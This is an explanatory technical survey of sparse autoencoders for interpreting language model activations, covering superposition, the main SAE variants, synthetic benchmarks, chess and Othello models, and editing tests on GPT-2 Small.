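# Sparse autoencoders, from toy models to frontier language models

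## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it is meant to recover

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes the internal activity of a larger network and rewrites it as a sum of a few items from a very long learned list. Researchers hope that each item stands for one concept, such as French text or program code, so that a person can see what the larger network is representing at a given moment. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Researchers first tested it on toy data for which they knew the right answer. By 2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had trained SAEs on the language models Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemma 2, for which nobody knows the right answer. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the method a lower priority after much simpler classifiers did better, though frontier laboratories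 still use it for some purposes.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Almost all current models are transformers, which process each token through a stack of layers. At each layer the model computes a list of numbers for the token, called an activation. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model still used in many experiments, the list is 768 numbers long. The layers share one running activation, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds its output to. An activation from the middle of the stream therefore includes the output of every earlier layer, which makes it a natural place to look for concepts.

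Each number in the list is called a neuron. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models, according to Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to a mixture of unrelated things. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect each neuron to have its own meaning, because one could apply any invertible linear map to the coordinates, undo it in the weights that read from them, and get a model that behaves identically.

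A better guess is that concepts are directions. If an activation is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, then a concept can be an arrow in that space, and the activation can lie a long way or a short way along it. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language software assigned to whole words: taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" lands near "queen". The general claim is the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as

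$$x \approx \sum_i f_i w_i,$$

where $x$ is the activation, each $w_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present.

A feature here loosely means a concept or property that the model itself represents. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron. They wrote with the third in mind but did not commit to it. None of the three lets anyone list the features of a working language model, which is the main reason SAEs are hard to judge.

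### Superposition

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model presumably represents far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. This is possible because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, every feature whose direction overlaps with it looks slightly active too.

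Elhage and colleagues showed this trade in small networks trained to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then reconstruct them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

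Three features in a plane show why the absence of features matters. The features are arrows A, B and C, each of length 1 and 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. We read a feature from an activation by taking the activation's dot product with that feature's arrow and replacing any negative result with zero.

| Features present (A, B, C) | Dot products | After dropping negatives |
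|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the reading is exact at any strength, so three features fit into two dimensions without error. When two features are active at strength 1, each reads 0.5. If one is less than half as strong as the other, the weaker one reads 0. When all three are equally active, the arrows cancel, and no method of reading could distinguish that activation from one with no active features.

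So the scheme works to the extent that features are rarely active together, which is why sparsity matters. If each of the three features is active on 1% of tokens, independently of the others, then only about 1% of the tokens with any active feature have two or more. If each is active on half of tokens, the share is 57%.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions don't overlap. How much of the polysemanticity in real language models comes from superposition is unsettled. For SAEs, superposition is mainly a reason to look for more directions than there are dimensions, rather than a proven fact they depend on.

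### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning, or sparse coding, means finding a set of directions such that each data point is a sum of only a few of them. It is much older than language models, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces SAEs directly to it. *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) described small patches of photographs as sums of learned patterns, penalizing both reconstruction error and the use of many patterns at once. Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images built from components they had chosen, and it found those components. On photographs, it produced small oriented edges, much like what cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Later work applied dictionary learning to language, starting with word embeddings. *Sparse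 Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2015) turned word vectors into longer, sparser ones, which human judges found more interpretable. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) argued that the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of vectors for the garment, the drawn match and the act of tying, and used about 2,000 shared "discourse atoms" to separate such senses. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to the activations of BERT, a 12-layer transformer. By the fourth layer, one learned direction nearly separated the verb "left" from all other uses of the word.

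Yun and colleagues had to solve a small optimisation problem for every activation to find out which directions it contained. An SAE replaces that search with a trained encoder that guesses the answer in one step. Its two halves are

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder on the left takes the dot product of the activation $x$ with each row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, adds a bias, and applies a function $\sigma$ that sets most of the results to zero. This is the procedure from the triangle, with learned arrows and a learned cut-off. Each entry of $z$ is called a latent, and it is active, or fires, when it is above zero. The decoder on the right rebuilds the activation by adding up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ that belong to the active latents, each scaled by its latent's value. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the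 dictionary, and there are many more of them than the activation has dimensions. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) used between 3,072 and 24,576 columns for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small.

Training adjusts the weights, over a very large number of activations, to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(z).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many latents, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily. Neither term refers to the model's features. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that the loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity, not recovery of the true structure. Many papers nevertheless call latents "features". Shi and colleagues keep the two words distinct because whether latents match the model's features still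 has to be established.

An SAE's encoder is deliberately limited to one step, a linear map followed by a simple cut-off. In the theory that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear map that must read every combination of $k$ active features needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly as $k^2$, while a solver that searches for a sparse explanation needs roughly $k$, up to logarithmic factors. Such a solver could therefore, in principle, recover features from activations that the SAE encoder cannot read correctly. The usual defence of the simple encoder is that the language model's later layers are also built from linear maps and simple nonlinearities, so they might not be able to use anything that only an elaborate solver can extract. Shi and colleagues note that this argument has not yet been tested empirically.

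### Five ways to make the latents sparse

The original recipe combines a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, with an L1 penalty, in which $S(z)$ is the sum of the latents' values. Researchers would rather penalise the number of active latents, but a count changes in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Penalising the sum also makes the latents' values too low, a side effect called shrinkage that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues set out to remove in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. For a single feature of true strength $a$, whose latent has value $f$, training minimises $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$, and the minimum is at $f = a - \lambda/2$, which is always too low. The recipe also has to fix the decoder's columns at length one. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the latents smaller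 and the columns longer, without making the latents any sparser.

TopK removes the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest latents on each token, setting the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this rule on GPT-4 at OpenAI in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. BatchTopK, a variant by Bussmann and colleagues, keeps the $n \times k$ largest latents across a batch of $n$ tokens, so a complex token can use more than $k$ latents and a simple one fewer. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison across the batch.

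JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. Values below the threshold become zero and values above it pass through unchanged, so false activations can be removed without shrinking the real ones. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a penalty on the number of active latents, using an approximate gradient to handle the discontinuities at the thresholds.

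Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, use BatchTopK's selection rule but also organise the dictionary into nested sections. Each section, from a short initial one up to the whole dictionary, must reconstruct the activation on its own. This pushes general concepts to the front of the dictionary. The nesting is a remedy for feature absorption, in which a specific latent takes over part of a general latent's role, so the general latent does not activate where it should.

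### Measuring and using the result

Two numbers describe almost every SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Variance explained is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

$$1 - \frac{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{mean of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average activation. An SAE that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For a dictionary of fixed size the two numbers pull against each other, since allowing more active latents makes reconstruction easier.

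The standard alternative to an SAE latent is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations $x$, labels each one for a single property, such as whether a request is harmful, and fits a direction $w$ and a bias $b$ so that $w \cdot x + b$ is positive when the property is present. This is quick and often accurate, but the researcher has to choose the property and supply the labels. Yun and colleagues argued that probes can therefore only verify structure that a researcher already suspects, a limitation that an unsupervised method can help address. A successful probe also does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

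Steering tests for use more directly. A researcher changes the activation while the model is running and watches what the model then writes. The simplest form adds a chosen direction to the activation. With an SAE one can instead clamp a latent, holding it at a value $c$ whatever the text. If $d_i$ is the decoder column of latent $i$, the edited activation is

$$x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i.$$

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend this form because it does not change the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. Replacing the activation with an edited reconstruction would mix the effect of the edit with the damage from the reconstruction error.

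### The argument from testbed to practice

Nobody can look up the true features of GPT-4, so we have to extrapolate from simpler settings to argue that an SAE on such a model can be trusted. That argument rests on five premises.

1. *A language model's activations are sparse sums of feature directions.* This is the linear representation hypothesis with sparsity added. It leaves out any concept that a model lays out along a curve instead of a line. An SAE trained at a single layer also sees only what a feature looks like there, however the feature develops across layers.

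2. *SAEs recover such features where researchers know what they are.* Researchers have this knowledge, the ground truth, when they built the data themselves or can compute the features independently, as with the position of the pieces in a board game. Good reconstruction is not enough. Arora and colleagues observed that one can write the vector for "tie" as a weighted sum in infinitely many ways, so a method has to arrive at the right directions and not merely at some that add up. It also has to fire them on the right inputs.

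3. *Where nobody knows the features, proxy metrics track recovery.* A proxy metric is a score that stands in for something one cannot measure, such as variance explained, or how well a written description predicts when a latent fires. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, gives the natural requirement: wherever the ground truth is available, the proxy should go up as true quality goes up. One can check this only on data with an answer key, and the premise carries the result over to models without one.

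4. *This continues to hold at scale.* The testbeds have known features and small dictionaries. Frontier models have an unknown number of features, and their dictionaries run to millions of latents.

5. *The recovered features let people do useful things.* Gao and colleagues say outright that the goal is features that are useful for applications, not a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. The cleanest test is a downstream task, one that can be stated without mentioning interpretability, such as catching harmful requests, where an SAE competes with a linear probe or a well-written prompt. Success at such a task need not vouch for the other four premises. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a latent can remain useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of what it does inside that model is wrong.

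## Synthetic data, where the true features are known

An SAE is easiest to check on synthetic data, which researchers build by choosing directions and adding them together. These data satisfy the linear representation hypothesis exactly, so researchers can't attribute an SAE's failure to the features not being directions.

### How sparsity determines what a network stores

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues supplied the template. Each input is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. A feature's number is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into $m$ numbers, fewer than $n$, and expands it again:

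$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Training reduces $\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance the researchers assign to feature $i$. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction the network gives to feature $i$, and if that column is near zero, the network has dropped the feature. Without the ReLU, the network keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the features are.

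Two features that must share a single number are enough to show what the ReLU changes. The network can keep one and drop the other, or it can store them as opposite ends of one line, with $W = [1, -1]$. Let each feature be present with probability $p = 1 - S$, give the first an importance of 1 and the second an importance of $I$, and ignore the bias. Dropping the second feature costs $Ip/3$, because the square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3. Sharing costs nothing when only one feature is present, since the other one's reading is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. When both are present, each reading is too low by the smaller of the two values, whose square averages 1/6. The cost of sharing is therefore $(1+I)\,p^2/6$, and sharing is cheaper whenever

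$$I > \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

The second feature has to be at least a third as important as the first if the features are present half the time, but only a two-hundredth as important if they are present 1% of the time. Elhage and colleagues found that the change from one arrangement to the other is abrupt in trained networks.

Features that occur together are harder to store. The networks gave correlated features perpendicular directions where there was room and otherwise placed them close together. With even less room, they kept only the shared direction $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ of a correlated pair $a$ and $b$, and lost the difference between the two. No method applied afterwards can separate two features merged this way, and arguably the network no longer has two features.

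### An early success

Elhage and colleagues proposed dictionary learning as one of three possible ways out of superposition. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge tried it in December 2022, in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim research report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They built the activations directly instead of taking them from a toy network. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, then made each activation by adding up about five of them, each scaled by a random number between 0 and 1. Some features fired more often than others. The researchers also meant some features to fire together, but their procedure correlated only the features' frequencies. Once it had set those frequencies, each feature fired independently of the rest.

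To score an SAE, they took each true feature, found the decoder column closest to it, and averaged the results:

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \, \cos(f_i, d_j).$$

Here $f_i$ is a true feature, $d_j$ is a decoder column, and the cosine is 1 when the two point the same way. The name stands for mean max cosine similarity. A dictionary of 512 random directions would score about 0.2 on these data, so the baseline is not zero.

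An ordinary ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty came close to 1. This surprised the researchers, who had thought the SAE might well reconstruct the data using directions unrelated to the true ones. Recovery was good for penalties between about 0.03 and 0.3, and for dictionaries from one to eight times the true number of features. Larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, though Sharkey later attributed part of the difficulty in finding good settings to their design mistake of dividing the penalty by the dictionary size. When the penalty was too low, the SAE reconstructed the activations well but recovered the features badly, so even the first experiments showed that reconstruction error is not a reliable measure of feature recovery.

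The team then looked for signs of success that can be checked without knowing the true features, such as latents that never fire (a hint that the dictionary is too large) and agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. These signs were enough to find roughly the right settings on the toy data. On a small language model that the team had trained, the same plots looked different, and Conjecture did not claim to have found that model's features. The report lists possible reasons. The autoencoders may have been too small or undertrained, which Sharkey later thought likely. The toy data may have been unrealistic, with only twice as many features as dimensions, no background noise, and perhaps the wrong correlations and frequencies. A real feature might also be a spread of directions instead of a single one.

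In early 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge made the toy data more like what they expected of a language model. In *Minor sparse coding update*, they used eight times as many features as dimensions, with frequencies that followed a power law. They also shrank the language model until its residual stream had only 16 dimensions. The plots for the toy data and the language model then looked much more alike, but results from a model that small are weak evidence about a useful one.

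### When theory guarantees recovery

Suppose first that we know the feature directions and only want to find out which ones are active. A standard result in sparse coding says that if no two directions overlap by more than $\mu$, then any activation made from fewer than

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

features has only one explanation that sparse, and minimising the L1 penalty finds it. For an overlap of 0.1 this covers up to five active features. The bound allows for the worst case, and in practice sparse methods work well beyond it.

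Learning the directions as well is much harder. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites classical results that the general problem is computationally intractable and that, under weak conditions, the data do not determine the answer. Proofs of recovery therefore add assumptions, typically that few features are active at once, that features fire independently and at similar rates, and that there are enough examples to show each feature alongside a variety of others. Even then, most proofs concern the best possible dictionary or an algorithm designed for the proof, and do not guarantee that a one-step encoder trained by gradient descent will recover the true directions.

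Language breaks several of these assumptions. Concepts occur together, so a feature may rarely appear without certain others. If two features always appear together in varying amounts, the data determine the plane that contains them but not which two directions in it are the features. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports a similar failure, in which SAEs learned combinations of the true features whatever the learning rate or sparsity penalty, and mostly still did so when 75% of their examples showed only one feature.

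Concepts also form hierarchies. A "golden retriever" feature, for example, should never fire without "dog". An SAE can describe a retriever with two latents, one for each concept, or with a single latent that points along the sum of the two directions. Feature absorption arises because the training loss favours the single latent, which is sparser and reconstructs just as well, even though the two separate latents match the true features.

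Finally, features differ enormously in how often they occur. Elhage and colleagues note that language models contain information about people, including some of the paper's authors, who presumably come up on fewer than one token in a million.

### Feature hedging and the wrong L0

Correlation between features is most clearly harmful when the dictionary has fewer latents than there are features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied this with two features in *Feature Hedging*. In one experiment, the second feature is present on 20% of tokens that have the first and 10% of tokens that do not.

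Consider an SAE with a single latent that fires whenever the first feature is present, and suppose that both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$. Let the latent's decoder column be $f_1 + h f_2$. On the tokens where it fires, the average squared error is

$$0.8\,h^2 + 0.2\,(1-h)^2.$$

The correct direction, $h = 0$, gives an error of 0.20, but the minimum error is 0.16, at $h = 0.2$. Squared error penalizes one large miss more than several small ones, so the error is lowest when the latent always includes a little of the second feature, an effect called feature hedging.

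A sparsity penalty can counteract hedging, because a latent that responds partly to the second feature will also fire when that feature appears alone, which raises L0. In the experiment, hedging occurred with an L1 coefficient of 0.001 and disappeared with one of 0.1. An SAE with a latent for each feature learned both features correctly despite the correlation. Language models presumably have more features than any dictionary has latents, so an SAE trained on one can't have a latent for each feature.

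An SAE with a dictionary of the right size can still learn the wrong directions if its L0 is wrong. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) cites *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) for this, and it can happen with the same two features. If the SAE has two latents but L0 is too low, so that only one can be active on each token, the first latent may handle every token that contains $f_1$. The sum above then applies unchanged, and the latent hedges by mixing the two features. If L0 is too high, so that both latents can be active on every token, the columns $f_1 - 0.3f_2$ and $f_2 - 0.3f_1$ can rebuild any mixture of the two features perfectly, using only positive values. The reconstruction error then no longer distinguishes these columns from the true directions. We can set the correct L0 with synthetic data, but nobody knows the correct value for a language model.

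### Two retests in 2026

Korznikov and colleagues objected that earlier synthetic tests typically used about twice as many features as dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models often have 32 or more latents per dimension. They used 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one decoder column had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

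When all the features were equally frequent, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the 3,200 features. BatchTopK found 3, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them on the same data. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's strict limit on every activation leaves training less freedom to settle on another solution. They also call its success an artefact of the simple setting, since TopK showed no comparable advantage over partly random dictionaries on a real language model.

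A rough calculation helps show how an SAE can explain two-thirds of the variance with the wrong directions. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, there is nearly always one with a cosine of about 0.35 to any vector we want to reconstruct. Subtracting its contribution removes about 12% of the squared length, and after 20 such steps only about 7% is left. A greedy search through directions unrelated to the true features could therefore explain around 90% of the variance. An SAE's encoder cannot search like this, but the calculation shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features when the dictionary is so large compared with the space.

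In the second setting, the features' frequencies ranged from about 6% of activations down to 3 in a million. All four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. The most frequent 8% of features account for about 55% of all firings, and the most frequent 43% for almost 99%. If TopK recovered features strictly in order of frequency, it would have missed only slightly more than 1% of firings. Missing rare features matters little for summarising what a model usually represents, but it is a problem for anyone looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

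Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to include the structure that Korznikov and colleagues left out. Their standard dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can fire only if its parent does, and never at the same time as its siblings. The dataset also has weak random correlations between features more generally. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, deliberately too few to represent every feature separately.

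Chanin and Garriga-Alonso score directions by pairing latents with true features one to one, whereas MMCS allows one latent to be the best match for several features. They also test whether each latent fires on the right inputs, using the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the firings are correct) with recall (how many of the true occurrences the latent detects). Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures despite poor reconstruction, with a peak F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression probes, trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features, averaged an F1 of 0.974. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the probes, because each had a threshold chosen to maximise its F1, while a latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero. Still, the SAEs did not match the probes at any L0 between 15 and 45, and raising L0 improved recall but reduced precision.

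Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of all the types tested but recovered the true features poorly. They choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, much like the greedy search above. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that the features overlapped more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. A more powerful encoder can evidently use accidental overlaps to rebuild an activation without finding the features that produced it. A better solver may therefore not extract the features that the simple encoder misses.

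The two groups disagree about Matryoshka SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four types on SynthSAEBench and got these results:

| SAE type | Variance explained, L0 = 20 | MMCS, L0 = 20 | Variance explained, L0 = 100 | MMCS, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

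Here Matryoshka comes last on recovery rather than first. The two groups used different scores and training settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also adjusted the Matryoshka training to revive latents that had stopped firing, and they did not test plain TopK. So the ranking of SAE types is not settled even on data where the true features are known. Both groups agree that the ranking by reconstruction can differ from the ranking by recovery.

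### How far the synthetic data resemble a language model

Korznikov and colleagues defend their simple data by arguing that realistic correlations would only make the task harder. But their data are harder than a language model's in another way, because the features are more crowded. Suppose all active features are equally strong and we measure each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's true direction. Some absent features will look present because their directions overlap with those of active features. The last row of this table estimates how many absent features would have a reading at least as high as a typical active feature's.

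| | Conjecture | Korznikov and colleagues | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions | 256 | 100 | 768 |
| Features | 512 | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Active on average | 5 | 20 | 34 |
| How features fire | independently | independently | in trees and correlated groups |
| Absent features that look present | practically none | about 40 | practically none |

In the data of Korznikov and colleagues, the false readings outnumber the 20 true ones. The ratio of 32 features per dimension is realistic, but 100 dimensions is far too few. A typical feature overlaps with its nearest neighbour by about 0.36. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B would typically have neighbours that close only if there were more than $10^{60}$ of them. The TopK SAE still learned the directions almost perfectly from the same data, so the other three types failed at a task that an SAE can do. The experiment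 is strong evidence that explaining variance doesn't guarantee recovering the true features, but weak evidence about what share of a language model's features an SAE finds.

SynthSAEBench is closer to real models on this point. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its overlaps match those of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B, though the billion is a guess. They present the benchmark as a minimum standard, because an SAE type that fails where the linear representation hypothesis holds by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. They also note that it reproduces patterns already seen on language models, where supervised probes outperform SAEs and Matryoshka SAEs learn good latents but reconstruct poorly. This is somewhat reassuring, but other kinds of synthetic data might reproduce the same patterns.

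Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that SAEs can fail even when the representation hypothesis is true. They also conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs and their training rather than the hypothesis, but their results do not support that stronger claim, because the hypothesis could also be false for a language model. They concede that some concepts may not be linear, that nobody knows the right settings for hierarchy or correlation, and that real networks may have properties no one has thought to model.

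The benchmark also provides many examples of even its rarest features. These occur in about 1 in 2,000 activations, so each appears roughly 100,000 times in the standard 200 million training samples. A language model feature that is active on one token in a million would appear only 200 times in a sample of that size.

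## Small trained networks, where some features are known

Researchers know the features in synthetic data because they choose them. They don't choose a trained network's features, but for some tasks they can work out some of the features it should have. A network that predicts legal chess moves, for example, has to keep track of where the pieces are, and a short program can compute those positions from the same moves. Researchers can then check whether an SAE has a latent for "knight on f3". They also need evidence that the network represents this property, so that an SAE could find it. A linear probe provides that evidence if it can read the property from the activations.

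### Reading a game board

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used two transformers with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations. One was trained on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves, the other on 16 million human chess games. Although both were trained only on lists of moves, the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. The team trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and compared their latents with simple properties of the board, each recording whether a given kind of piece is on a given square. Chess has 768 of these properties (12 kinds of piece on 64 squares) and Othello has 128 (two colours of disc on 64 squares).

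The first of their two scores, coverage, takes the single latent that best detects each property and averages the results:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_i F_1(z_i, g).$$

Here $G$ is the set of properties, and latent $z_i$ counts as on when it exceeds a chosen fraction of its maximum value. The second score, board reconstruction, combines latents. For each property, the team used 1,000 games to list the latents that predict it with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they predicted the property whenever any latent on its list fired, and computed the F1 score of the resulting board.

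| | SAE on a network with random weights | SAE on the trained network | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The scores for random weights matter because an SAE could in principle pick up board facts from the text of the moves alone. It mostly can't, so the scores for the trained network reflect something the network learned. (A breakdown by property in the same paper gives lower chess scores for the trained network, 0.41 and 0.67, but the order is the same.)

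Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many latents detect a configuration of pieces, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3. Suppose ten latents each fire only on a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3. Each has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.1, so the best F1 is 0.18. Together they detect the knight every time. The SAE has therefore kept the information about the board, even though many of its latents don't match the features a chess player would list.

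Sparsity probably encourages this. A chess position can contain 32 pieces, and representing a common group of pieces with one latent activates fewer latents than representing each piece separately. Board games may therefore exaggerate the problem. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that features in an Othello model are far denser than those in language models. In some layers, L0 approached 128, the full width of that model.

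The gap between the best latent and the probe varied widely across properties. Both scored 1.00 at detecting whether the player to move is in check. The probe scored 0.93 at detecting whether that player could give check on the next move, while the best latent scored 0.54. The probe scored only 0.68 on forks, in which one piece attacks two others, so it is unclear whether the network represents forks in a form that an SAE could recover.

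Some high scores were weak evidence that the network represented the board. On the network with random weights, one latent had an F1 of 0.93 for detecting whether the player still had a queen, presumably because queens tend to disappear as the move number rises. An SAE on the first layer of the trained network, which holds little board information, scored 0.52 on board reconstruction when pieces on their starting squares counted and 0.01 when they didn't. Karvonen and colleagues excluded those pieces from the main chess results.

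The usual proxy metrics broadly tracked SAE quality, since the best board scores came from SAEs that combined good reconstruction with a low L0. But SAEs with 8,192 latents represented the board better than those with 4,096, even though the two sizes looked equally good on the proxies.

### Changing one fact and leaving another alone

A latent can detect a property without giving any control over it. Two tests on GPT-2 Small measured whether editing SAE latents can change one piece of information in an activation without disturbing the rest.

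In one small grammar problem, a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier traced which attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens) solve this problem. The heads rely on three attributes: the name that should come next, the name that occurs twice, and which of the two came first.

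Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used the three attributes to build a dictionary by hand. The vector for "the answer is Mary" is simply

$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{answer is Mary}) - \text{mean}(a),$$

where $a$ is the output of one attention head. The overall mean plus three such vectors, one for each attribute, reconstructs an activation well. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, one computes $a - u_{\text{Mary}} + u_{\text{Mike}}$. For the answer and the order of the names, such edits led to the same next token as swapping in the activation from a real sentence about Mike more than 80% of the time. (Edits to the repeated name often made too little difference to judge.) The handmade dictionary therefore set a standard for the SAEs. An SAE edit could remove a few latents that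 were active on the original sentence and add a few from the target sentence, with a search choosing which.

In the first evaluation, in May 2024, ReLU SAEs trained on sentences of this one kind gave less control than the handmade dictionary. With SAEs trained on general web text, 32 or more latents often had to be changed to have a noticeable effect. These SAEs did about as well as task-trained SAEs whose decoder directions were random and fixed.

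Within weeks the same team partly reversed this. *SAEs Discover Meaningful Features in the IOI Task* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) attributed much of the failure to how the team had trained and selected the SAEs. After a more careful search, gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, nearly matched the handmade dictionary while changing only two latents. TopK SAEs with three active latents did even better in most cases. In the published version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) concluded that gated and TopK SAEs are competitive with the handmade dictionary, but plain ReLU SAEs are not.

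This is good evidence that SAEs can find useful units, but only under favorable conditions. The successful SAEs were trained only on this one kind of sentence, and the team chose the gated ones partly by how well they worked for editing. The team set k to three for TopK because they knew how many attributes the task has. Plain SAEs trained on web text, which are closer to what people use in practice, did worse than plain SAEs trained on the task. Edits were also less accurate when latents were chosen by their apparent meaning instead of by searching for ones that worked.

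The task-trained SAEs tended to split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning. Where one head's input contained both names, they learned latents for the answer but hardly any for the repeated name, whose vectors were slightly shorter. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the answer's vectors, latents for the repeated name appeared. Both names affected the model's output, so an SAE can miss a feature that the model uses just because another feature is slightly larger.

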